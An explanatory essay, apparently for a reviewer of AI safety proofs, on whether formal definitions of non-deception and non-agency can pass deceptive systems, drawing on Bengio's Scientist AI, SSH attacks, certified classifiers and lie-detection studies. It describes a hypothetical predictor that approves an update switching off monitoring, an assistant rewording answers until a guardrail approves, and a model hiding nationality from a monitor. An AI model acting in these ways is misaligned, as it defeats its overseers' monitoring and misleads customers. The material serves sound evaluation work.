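This is an advantage over the case of the developer who rewarded his assistant for renewals, where training favoured false passes because they sold better. Here the designers' choice of H affects the guardrail and the safety analysis, but training never rewards a predictor for making H more or less likely. Training therefore doesn't push the predictor towards a gap in the definition of H.

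Bengio and colleagues make "no signal" precise with shuffles. A shuffle σ rearranges possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats shuffled predictors exactly as it treats the originals:

$$\Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = \Pr(Q \to Q')$$

Here Q → Q′ means that one step of training turns the predictor Q into Q′. Training that meets this condition can't favour a predictor just because it leads to one of two futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. The paper also considers applying the same symmetry to a finished predictor, and proves that the exact posterior Pₙ has it.

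In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects which. Any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the predictor gives for "up" becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 3/4 when it is below 5 and 1/4 when it is above, and each forecast would be perfectly accurate. The symmetry rules this predictor out, because swapping up and down turns it into one that steers towards −5. But a predictor that steers towards 0 is unchanged by the swap, so the symmetry doesn't rule it out.

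That predictor is a false pass if the definition is meant to capture having no goals. In the full design, the scaffold chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit criteria, so Q would not make this choice. But the example still shows that a predictor can have the symmetry and steer the world. The amount of protection also depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

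### Proved and unproved steps

The paper labels results that follow deductively "Theorem" or "Proposition" and the rest "Claim", "Argument" or "Assumption", which makes an auditor's work easier. The main steps divide as follows.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved from the two assumptions above |
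| R_shell is small | Argued; the appendix derives a bound from further assumptions about geometry |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of a training signal |
| An objective that rewards outcomes breaks the formal symmetry | Argued for one important class of objectives |
| Q approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Statements written as facts mean what people take them to mean | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
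| The guardrail would be adequate if Q equalled the posterior | Assumed |
| The predictor has no goals | Argued; no theorem states it |

The assumption about meaning matters because a predictor might treat "this claim is true" as "an expert would say this". Bengio and colleagues argue that training should favour the literal meaning, because one underlying fact explains many people's statements more compactly than a separate account of each statement. They class this reasoning among their "empirical adequacy premises", which someone would have to test on a real system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recounts an older, related problem, in which an AI that learns to predict camera images can only tell you what the cameras will show, even if somebody has tampered with them.

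### Where a false pass could enter

The theorem limits the chance that a_H(Q) is greater than A_safe. Agency is not part of the theorem, so the claim that Q has no goals rests on the informal argument about training. The insurance developer must therefore defend two adequacy premises. The first is that a predictor outside the dangerous set is safe in the sense the reviewer cares about. The second is that a network has no goals if its training never rewarded consequences. LawZero writes that the training "does not produce a schemer", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

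No test on the finished network fills this gap. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training, because ordinary errors would break it in the finished Q. They concede that the training's symmetry is hard to certify from behaviour.

To predict people, a network may need to model how they plan, and some of that machinery might come to pursue a goal of its own that training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a hidden planner would either show up in the Explainer's statements or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the loss penalises and the theorem covers. They admit that the statements might never reveal beliefs the network can't put into words. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives some reason for optimism, arguing that prediction is easier for a network to adopt as intended because it is a simple objective. But Bengio and colleagues' reply is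 weakest for a planner that needs only one error. A predictor could answer everything accurately until someone asks whether a certain software update is safe, then approve the update, which switches off all monitoring. Its loss would be very low, and the argument about many coordinated errors would not apply.

**Harm that the posterior doesn't capture.** Suppose the dataset has nothing connecting vague answers with uninsured losses. The flood answer then counts as harmless under Pₙ, and also under a perfectly trained Q. The guardrail releases the answer and customers lose their homes, but Q still isn't dangerous by the definition, because it measures harm with Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough to identify the relevant hazards.

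Even a well-informed posterior might not be enough, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects add up, the total increase is 10, which raises a risk of one in a million to about 2%. The argument therefore requires the separate assumption that a_H(Pₙ) is no greater than A_safe. It also requires that withholding an answer be the cautious choice, which is false when a customer asks whether to leave her house before a flood.

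**Agency outside the predictor.** A program that repeatedly asks Q what an agent would do to reach some goal, and then does it, is an agent even if Q is not. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described this possibility themselves in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) deliberately place agency in the scaffold and surround the predictor with further controls, such as limits on tools, independent checks and monitoring. They note that the predictor and its surroundings may need to be assessed together as one system. The claim of non-agency therefore holds only when Q is assessed alone.

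The selection pressure that LawZero kept out of the predictor's training can return when an assistant rewords an answer until the guardrail approves it. Suppose the guardrail has a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving each wording of a misleading answer, independently of the others. If the assistant tries 1,000 wordings, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The theorem does not cover this case, because Bengio and colleagues leave both adversarial queries and the safety of agentic scaffolds to later work.

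The company's own choices can have the same effect. If it trains five predictors, each in a consequence-invariant way, and keeps the one whose answers bring in the most renewals, it is selecting for consequences. The paper's introduction rules out letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors, but the formal condition covers only the updates within a training run. The reviewer should ask how the company chose the version it is offering.

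### What the formal version added

The 2025 proposal, argued "without using any equations", described agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act in the world). It proposed keeping the intelligence, removing the goal-directedness and restricting the affordances to giving probabilities. On this account, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. The 2026 shuffles turn that idea into a mathematical condition.

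The earlier argument also relied heavily on the end point of training. Each question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained predictor has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. But real training stops before it reaches perfection, and the 2025 proposal acknowledged that the resulting errors needed further work. The theorem applies at every step of training. It uses separate numbers for how rare dangerous predictors are and how much training favours them, so people can debate each one, even if they can't measure either yet.

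The treatment of self-fulfilling predictions also changed. One suggestion in 2025 was to have the AI predict a world in which it didn't exist or had no influence. Such predictions could be wrong in a world where people act on them. In the 2026 design, the AI instead predicts what would happen if the scaffold released a particular figure. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from LawZero published between the two papers, describes making predictions of this second kind accurately as an open problem.

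*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, objects that an AI without goals could still give dangerous advice. Asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to stop such answers, but it works only if the posterior assigns the harm a high enough probability. The post also argues that learning causes from data requires either acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects. If this second objection is right, Scientist AI would be worse at science, but that would not give it goals.

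The post's objection to human data is more relevant to the insurance reviewer. According to the post, an AI that learns from human text can play a malicious character. The 2026 design addresses this by labelling claims as claims and by training the predictor from scratch. However, the short-term plan in the 2025 proposal was to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. Training would then start from a network that has already learned to imitate people, so the argument that random starting networks are rarely dangerous would not apply.

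## Proved systems that failed at the definition: encryption, image classifiers and verified software

Proofs of non-deception are too new to have a track record, so the insurance reviewer has to look at older uses of safety proofs in encryption, image classification and software verification. In each field, some systems failed although nobody had found an error in the proof.

### SSH and the missing length field

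Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to servers and control them over a network. SSH sends data in encrypted packets, each with a message authentication code (MAC), which is computed with a secret key and lets the receiver detect tampering. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, called the existing encryption insecure, proposed several fixes and proved the modified versions secure. The proofs covered only these versions, although people sometimes say that SSH itself had a security proof.

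Cryptographers usually define "secure" through a game. The attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and must work out which. He may also send the receiver other ciphertexts (encrypted messages) and see what comes back. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. This definition is demanding because an attacker can win without decrypting a single word.

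In the 2002 version of the game, the receiver takes in a complete ciphertext and returns either the message or one fixed error symbol. The model has no packet-length field. A real SSH server receives its data in pieces and has to find where each packet ends from the length in its first four bytes, which are encrypted. So the server decrypts the first block, reads the length, waits for that many bytes, and only then checks the MAC.

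In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, turned this waiting into an attack. SSH most commonly used a mode called CBC, in which the receiver recovers each block of the message from two blocks of ciphertext:

$$p_i = c_{i-1} \oplus F^{-1}(c_i)$$

Here F⁻¹ is decryption with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Suppose the attacker wants to read the block p\* behind the ciphertext block c\*, and c′ is the ciphertext block that came before it. He sends c\* again, this time as the first block of a new packet. The server decrypts it to q = cₙ ⊕ F⁻¹(c\*), where cₙ is the last block of the previous packet. It follows that

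$$p^* = c' \oplus c_n \oplus q$$

The attacker has seen c′ and cₙ on the network, so each bit of q he learns gives him a bit of the secret. The server reads the first 32 bits of q as a length. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time until the server has the number of bytes it expects, at which point the MAC check fails and the server closes the connection. He works out the length from the number of bytes he sent, which gives him 32 bits of the message without breaking the cipher.

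If the server accepted any length, the attack would always work, but it would take about 2²⁷ blocks on average. OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH implementations at the time, rejected lengths above 2¹⁸ bytes and lengths that didn't fit the block size. The attacker could recover 32 bits only if a random length passed both checks, which had a chance of about 2⁻¹⁸ (one in 262,144). A simpler attack needed to pass only the first check and recovered 14 bits with a chance of about 2⁻¹⁴ (one in 16,384).

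These are small chances, and each failure closes the connection. The danger was greatest for a secret that a program resends whenever it reconnects, such as a password. In that case, 16,400 connections would be enough to recover 32 bits. The 32-bit attack worked reliably when Albrecht and colleagues tested it on a server they had altered to pass the first check about one time in four. On an unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 bits in the time they had.

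The flaw damaged the theorem more than it harmed users. One of the proved variants starts each packet with a fresh random block and adds random padding. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson described an attack that would win the game every time if this variant were added to OpenSSH in the obvious way. The attacker picks two messages that differ in one block, which begins with the number 0 in one message and 32 in the other, then sends the encrypted block back as the start of a new packet. The server closes the connection if it reads a length of 0 and waits for more data if it reads 32. Three other variants that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure resist the attacks.

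The definition had the right goal, since everyone agreed that an attacker should not be able to tell the two messages apart. But it was wrong about what the attacker could do and observe, because its model left out the waiting server. Cryptographers include the attacker's powers in the definition of "secure", so they had to change the definition.

### Four repairs and another attack

Paterson and Watson made the first repair in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010). They defined security for a receiver that stores incoming data in a buffer, and proved that SSH meets this definition when it uses counter mode instead of CBC. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption in the Presence of Ciphertext Fragmentation* (2012), Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues objected that this definition was too closely tied to SSH, and wrote a general one. In their definition, the receiver accepts fragments of any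 size, may return nothing until it has enough data, and can return several different errors.

The general definition raised a new question about the game's rule that the attacker may not ask the receiver to decrypt the challenge. The rule is easy to state for whole ciphertexts, but a fragment can contain the end of the challenge and the beginning of a forgery, so Boldyreva and colleagues had to decide where in such a fragment the ban ends. They also formally defined two further goals: hiding the boundaries between packets, and preventing an attacker from making the receiver wait indefinitely. SSH had encrypted the length field to achieve the first goal, and that encryption, combined with CBC, made the 2009 attack possible.

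In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues made the third repair in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*. They corrected the 2012 definition and extended it to integrity, which means that nobody can change the stream of messages unnoticed. They then proved three newer encryption modes secure, including ChaCha20-Poly1305, which had become OpenSSH's default the year before. They also found that OpenSSH's patch against the 2009 attack had left a related attack open, in which the attacker measures time instead of counting bytes. An internet scan found 130,980 OpenSSH servers that were probably still vulnerable to the original attack.

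Then Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, broke the integrity of two of the three newly proved modes. Each side of an SSH connection counts the packets it sends and receives, and the MAC depends on the count, so a missing packet should cause an error. The counts carry on from the unencrypted messages that open the connection, but the 2016 proofs assumed that they start at 0 when encryption begins. An attacker can insert a harmless extra message among those unencrypted ones, which puts the client's count one ahead, and later delete the first encrypted packet from the server. The two counts then match again, and neither side notices. This lets the attacker switch off, for example, a defence that hides the timing of a user's keystrokes.

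Bäumer and colleagues scanned SSH servers and found that 71.6% supported an affected mode. The false assumption was hard to spot because the 2016 paper omitted the pseudocode that contained it. They found the same assumption in the 2002 analysis. People working on TLS, the protocol that protects websites, had dealt with the problem in 2015 by going back to resetting the counters after someone pointed out a similar attack on a draft. Terrapin works best against ChaCha20-Poly1305 and does not work against the original form of CBC, which the 2009 attack had broken.

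The newest definition lets the attacker set the counters before the encrypted channel opens. Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, apply it to eight modes and three kinds of attacker: one who sees only ciphertexts, one who also knows the messages, and one who chooses them. Four modes fail against the weakest attacker, and only one, AES-GCM, is secure against all three. The definition can also be too strict in practice. It rejects the original form of CBC because of an attack that succeeds with probability 2⁻⁷², which Schwenk and colleagues call impractical.

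Each repair covered the attack that prompted it, but the repairs of 2010 to 2016 did not prevent the next attack. The proofs still had some value, and someone who chose counter mode in its original form because of its 2002 proof would have chosen well. It resisted the 2009 attack, received a better proof in 2010 and was unaffected by Terrapin. Under the 2026 definition it is secure against the weakest attacker, and an attacker who knows the messages has about a one in four billion chance of a forgery.

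### The dispute over "provable security"

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued for years that cryptographers expect too much of such proofs. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they wrote that the theorem-proof paradigm is "often of limited relevance here". In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), they argued that even elegant definitions miss many types of attack. According to Menezes's web page, a journal published the 2013 paper despite very unfavourable reports from both referees.

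Their review, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), divides a security proof into a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself, and gives examples of failure in each. They would rather call the whole thing an "argument", which any educated person can try to question, because non-specialists don't expect to question a proof. The insurance reviewer is in the same position as those non-specialists when Lean reports no errors.

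In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that two Bluetooth devices can safely agree on a secret key. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, and their owner compares six-digit numbers on the two screens to check that nobody has interfered. In Lindell's proof the number depends on the whole point, but in the real protocol it depends only on the point's first coordinate. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann replaced the second coordinate with 0 in both directions. The numbers on the screens still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with the key 0, which the attacker also knew. The attack exploited a mismatch between the mathematical model and the running system, not a gap in the definition of security.

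Koblitz and Menezes also describe something close to definitional Goodharting, where designers sometimes change a protocol to make a proof go through, and the change can open it to attacks that the definition doesn't cover. In a related case, Hugo Krawczyk removed a checking step from a key-agreement protocol because his proof didn't seem to need it. The step had been there to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to it. The proof also had flaws, so the definition was only partly at fault.

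The cryptographer Oded Goldreich replied to the first of these papers in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), calling its claims "utterly wrong". He argued mainly that an attacker almost always does something the designer did not expect, so the designer cannot rely on intuition about how people normally use the system or list the attacks in advance. He thought the only justifiable assumptions about an attacker concern computing power. He wanted a clear definition of what the system must prevent whatever the attacker does, because vague language can describe the damage after an attack but cannot specify beforehand everything that would count as damage.

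Both sides are partly right about SSH. The 2002 definition followed Goldreich's advice to quantify over every attacker strategy, but it considered only strategies that use whole ciphertexts. Because the definition was precise, though, critics could name the exact assumption that had failed, and others could replace it and prove new theorems. This supports the common view among cryptographers that their field learns from failed definitions. Koblitz and Menezes concede that proofs enforce discipline and rule out whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. But in 2009 and again in 2023, cryptographers learned of the gap from an attack, after people had deployed the systems.

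### Certified image classifiers

Image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Certification is meant to rule this out. For an image x, a certificate guarantees that the classifier f gives the same answer to every image close to x:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Other certificates measure distance differently. In each case, a small distance stands in for the intended concept, a change that makes no difference to what a person sees.

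In 2020, two groups showed that this substitution can fail in opposite directions. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits within the certified range until human labellers read a different digit. The classifier kept giving the old answer, as its certificate guaranteed, and so was wrong. Some certificates for these digits allowed changes of up to 0.4. Changes of up to 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so a classifier with valid certificates of that size for all its digits would have to give them all the same answer.

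In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein changed images by far more than the certified range, but in ways people would hardly notice, such as smooth shifts in shading. They chose changes that made the classifier give a wrong answer and issue a certificate for it. The certificate was true, since no small further change would have altered the answer, but a user would naturally take it as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image.

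Changing ε can't repair both failures. A smaller ε excludes more of the changes that turn one digit into another, but it also leaves more unnoticeable changes outside the range, and a larger ε does the reverse. Closing both gaps would require defining which changes leave a picture the same for a person, which is a large part of what the classifier was supposed to learn. Both attacks were on classifiers from 2020, but this difficulty doesn't depend on how good a classifier is.

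### Verified distributed systems

In software, the definition is the specification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers cooperate to provide one service. Their developers had proved that the implementations met their specifications. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

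| Where the bug lay | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, storage and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Proved protocol code | 0 |

Most of these bugs resemble the insurance company's extra program that cut the word "not" out of answers. The proofs relied on false assumptions about the surrounding code. Only three bugs were in the specifications. The remedy also differed from the one for SSH. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The zero in the last row is good evidence that the proofs were effective, though the search was not exhaustive.

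### How far these cases carry over to deception

In all three fields, people found the failure by looking outside the proof. They watched how a real server behaved, asked human viewers what digit they saw, or tested the code around the verified part. Rechecking the proofs for logical errors would not have exposed any of these gaps.

However, flaws in a definition of encryption are easier to discover than flaws in a definition of deception. Many people want to break SSH, to steal data or to publish a paper, and anyone can install a copy of the server and practise on it. A customer whom the assistant has misled about flood cover doesn't know she has been misled, and may not find out until her house floods. Years without a reported failure are therefore weaker evidence for a definition of non-deception than for a definition of encryption.

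Feedback was also faster once someone had found a problem. Bäumer and colleagues told 33 vendors about Terrapin in October and November 2023, and 28 of them had published patches by February 2024. They could do this because nobody had to debate whether deleting a packet unnoticed was a breach. If the assistant gave a misleading answer, people would first have to debate whether it counted as one. The image classifiers are closer to the reviewer's problem because their certificates also depend on a human judgement, though people usually agree about whether a digit is a 3 or an 8.

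If the insurance developer hasn't trained or selected the assistant for renewals, he has one advantage over the designer of an encryption scheme. People deliberately look for gaps in the scheme, but nothing would be pushing the assistant towards a gap in its definition.

These cases show that a valid proof can coexist with a serious gap in the definition for years, even when experts wrote the definition and other experts were trying to break it. They do not show how often this happens, because they are well known for having failed, and a proved system that works for twenty years rarely gets a paper. The 16 bugs found in three systems do not give a failure rate either, because three research prototypes are not a random sample of verified software. To estimate how likely such a gap is in a particular definition of deception, the reviewer has to examine that definition.

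## Testing the definition on cases

The insurance reviewer can test a definition on cases. She should start with the tests that take little work, because a definition that fails one of them doesn't need the more demanding ones. On the first day she should also ask the developer for a record of every definition he tried. She won't use the record until the end, but nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

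### Vacuity and mutation

A proof is vacuous if it is valid but the statement it proves holds only because the case it covers never arises. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of a rule that an acknowledgment must follow every request. The rule holds in any system where nobody sends a request. The developer's theorem could be vacuous in the same way. Suppose his file counts a sentence as asserted only if it begins with "I confirm that", and the assistant never uses those words. The assistant then meets the definition with the 9/10 threshold whatever it tells customers.

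The reviewer can test for this by trying to prove that the condition never occurs, in this case that the assistant never asserts anything. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls such a statement an antecedent failure mutation. If Lean accepts the proof, the original theorem is vacuous. Certora, which makes verification software for blockchain contracts, automates a similar check by adding "assert false" to each rule. This assertion should fail. If it passes, no input reaches it. In an example from Certora's documentation, a rule starts by looking up the balance of account 0. The contract always rejects this lookup, so the rule passes without testing anything.

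A theorem may be vacuous even if the reviewer can't prove that it is, because her prover may not be good enough. It is better to ask the developer for one conversation that meets all the theorem's conditions, with a Lean proof that it does, because one such example shows that the theorem isn't vacuous.

A theorem can also have a part that doesn't affect whether it is true. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Kupferman and Vardi formalised this property, called vacuity, in 2003 for formulas that hold. The reviewer can look for such parts by changing the theorem one part at a time. For example, she can replace "at least 9/10" with "less than 9/10". If both versions of the theorem are true, the assistant never asserts anything, because no probability is in both ranges.

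Vacuous passes are common enough in hardware design that commercial tools now check for them routinely. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) repeats an IBM estimate that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new design. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, points out that engineers don't consider every vacuous pass a problem, and that some methods of detecting them are slow.

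Mutation testing changes the system instead of the theorem. A tester puts deliberate faults into a program and checks whether verification then fails. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) presents a tool that does this with 40 kinds of fault for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Amaral ran the tool on 794 programs, examined some of the faults that verification had missed, and found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code on average. The insurance reviewer could alter the model of the assistant so that it asserts sentences at random. If Lean has rounded the threshold down to 0, the theorem is still provable, which exposes the mistake.

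*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) applies a related idea called coverage. A part of a system is uncovered if verification would still succeed with anything in its place. Suppose the assistant has three parts. The first estimates probabilities, the second removes every sentence below 0.9, and the third chooses which of the remaining sentences to say. The third part is uncovered. The theorem holds whether it chooses the most helpful sentence or the one that sells the most policies, and the second option produces the flood answer. Coverage can therefore point to a real gap in the definition. But every proof leaves something uncovered, so the reviewer still has to recognize that this part matters.

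Tests like these are especially useful when an AI has written the definition. How often such definitions fail seems to depend heavily on the task. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), AI agents translated the rules for who may join clinical trials into Dafny. Of the 144 specifications on which they initially agreed, 142 passed a set of mutation tests, and one of the other two was impossible to satisfy. Those rules reduced to numerical thresholds, which are much easier to formalise than deception. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), models wrote checks for the intermediate steps of programs. Many of these checks failed on correct programs or were too weak to reject faulty ones, such as a check that a list has at least zero items, which is true of every list.

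A weak specification can look reasonable. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes one that a language model wrote for a program that swaps capital and small letters. The verifier accepted it, but it only required the program to turn a small letter into some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q", and it allowed any result for other characters. It also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

Mutation tests detect only the kinds of fault that someone thought of. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) creates faulty programs by swapping plus and minus or "and" and "or", and uses a language model for subtler errors when necessary. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose wrong outputs and scores a specification by the fraction it rejects. This works for programs with one right answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026)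 points out that when several outputs are right, a mutation can turn one right answer into another, and accepting it then wrongly counts against the specification. A question about flood cover has many honest answers, so somebody would have to judge each altered answer.

These tests take a few hours of work and some computer time. They catch empty theorems and mistakes such as the rounded threshold. A definition with a real threshold of 9/10 passes them, because the proof fails for an assistant that asserts improbable sentences.

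### Substituting a known deceiver

Next, the reviewer takes a system she knows is deceptive and tries to prove the same theorem about it. If she succeeds, she has found a false pass.

For the insurance file, she could write a short program that gives the sentence about burst pipes whenever a customer without flood cover asks about floods, and give it the same probability estimates as the assistant. Because that sentence has a probability of 0.99, the developer's proof should apply to the program with hardly any changes. The program might take an afternoon to write, and it would refute the definition.

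If the proof fails for the substitute, it may be because the proof depends on details of the developer's code, and another proof might still show that the substitute meets the definition. She should therefore look for a particular answer that violates the definition. Even then, the violation may have nothing to do with the deception. If the substitute fails because it gave some harmless remark a probability of 0.88, she should remove the remark and try again.

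She can do the same with other definitions. For the causal-game check, she could substitute the S that receives an extra payment for defending. For a proof of non-agency that relies on frozen weights, she could substitute the mouse that follows the flag. If the argument is about how training worked, as with the disinterested predictor, she has to substitute a training process, such as one where the company trains five predictors and keeps the one that brings in the most renewals.

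A bad definition can pass this test if the substitute is too obviously deceptive. An assistant that knows a policy excludes floods and says it covers them counts as deceptive under almost any definition. Someone other than the developer should therefore build the substitutes, which should resemble the real assistant in everything except the deception.

### Sixty known deceivers

One substitute can refute a definition, but it takes many to estimate how often a definition fails. Suppose the reviewer has 60 systems that she knows to be deceptive, and the definition D catches all of them. If D misses a fraction m of such systems, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

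$$(1-m)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

So she can be fairly confident that D misses no more than about 5% of deceivers like these. If D misses one of the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%. To lower the bound to 1%, she would need 299 deceivers with no misses, and to lower it to 0.1%, 2,995 with no misses.

The bound applies only to deceivers drawn in the same way as the 60, so it is weak evidence about a system that someone selected to pass. Any assistant that reaches the reviewer with a valid proof has already passed D, so if it deceives customers, it belongs to the group that D misses. None of her 60 cases comes from that group. In the earlier selection calculation, the developer almost always kept a deceptive assistant even though D caught 95% of deceivers. With a miss rate of 0.1%, he still kept one 11% of the time.

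Training against a detector can have a similar effect. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a lie detector to send suspicious answers to trusted reviewers while labelling training data. Undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion, so the detector still missed some deception in the largest models.

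As known cases, the reviewer could use "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes a contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to detect lies by 13 model organisms. The organisers first asked a model the same question several times without pressure to find out what it believed. If it later consistently contradicted that belief, they labelled the answer a lie.

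The final ranking used AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so guessing gets 0.5. A simple baseline, in which a second AI read and judged each conversation, averaged 0.96 on one set of conversations and 0.56 on the other. EleutherAI's methods averaged 0.926 using only the conversations and 0.945 with access to the model's internals as well. A formal definition gives only a pass or a fail, so balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, is a better comparison. By that measure, the two methods scored 0.832 and 0.890. All these results come from the contest's validation sets, before the organisers had announced the final scores.

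A definition could flag every lie in such a contest but not the flood answer. Many of the lies were false statements that a judge could check against its own knowledge, such as one model's claim that Somalia was a delicious pasta. EleutherAI notes that deception by omission or distorted reporting is harder to label and detect, and calls it "still off the map".

The developer can also fit a definition to the known cases. Teams in the contest could submit a detector every 30 minutes. EleutherAI found that once scores were near the maximum, two detectors with almost the same score could behave very differently on a new kind of deception. The reviewer should therefore keep her cases secret and use them once.

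The variety of test cases also matters more than their number. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings. In one, a model had to choose a chess move after being told that playing too well would get it shut down. When detectors were trained on half the types of lie, their average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Someone who adjusts a formal definition until it fits a set of examples can likewise end up with one that fails on other types of lie. If D caught every lie in all 12 settings, and the settings were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of new settings where D fails would be 22%, however many examples each setting contained.

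### Are the known cases really deception?

These tests assume that the reviewer knows which systems are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples of systems known to be strategically deceptive, meaning that they systematically try to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper is about detectors, but testing a definition based on intention requires the same examples.

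The first difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A stick insect's body deceives predators, but the insect can't stop looking like a stick. A dog that whines at the door, gets let out and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is to see what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it goes on whining, it is probably acting out of habit. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if he thought his opponent would see through the bluff.

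In one experiment, researchers trained an AI model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this or picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to know. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends varying the incentives and the oversight to tell planning from habit, but warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

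The second difficulty is role-play. Language models are usually trained to be honest, so experimenters often put them in a story that encourages lying. In an example from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, adrenaline running through his veins, and assures the president that everything is secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher.

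In another case, a user asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help him build a bioweapon, and told it to reply with only one letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie, but it then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. A model trying to trick him would be unlikely to reveal that.

Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a trading-firm scenario much like the one Shkolnikov used. His method of varying what the manager knows helps with the first difficulty, because a reflex shouldn't depend on her knowledge, but not with the second, because a model playing a dishonest trader would also consider what she knows.

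*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 38 models tested lied at least once in a party game where the easiest way to win was to lie about one's secret role. This is weak evidence that the models are deceivers, because the game is role-play by design and a single lie is a low bar. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and a model that lies in only 10% of trials has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30.

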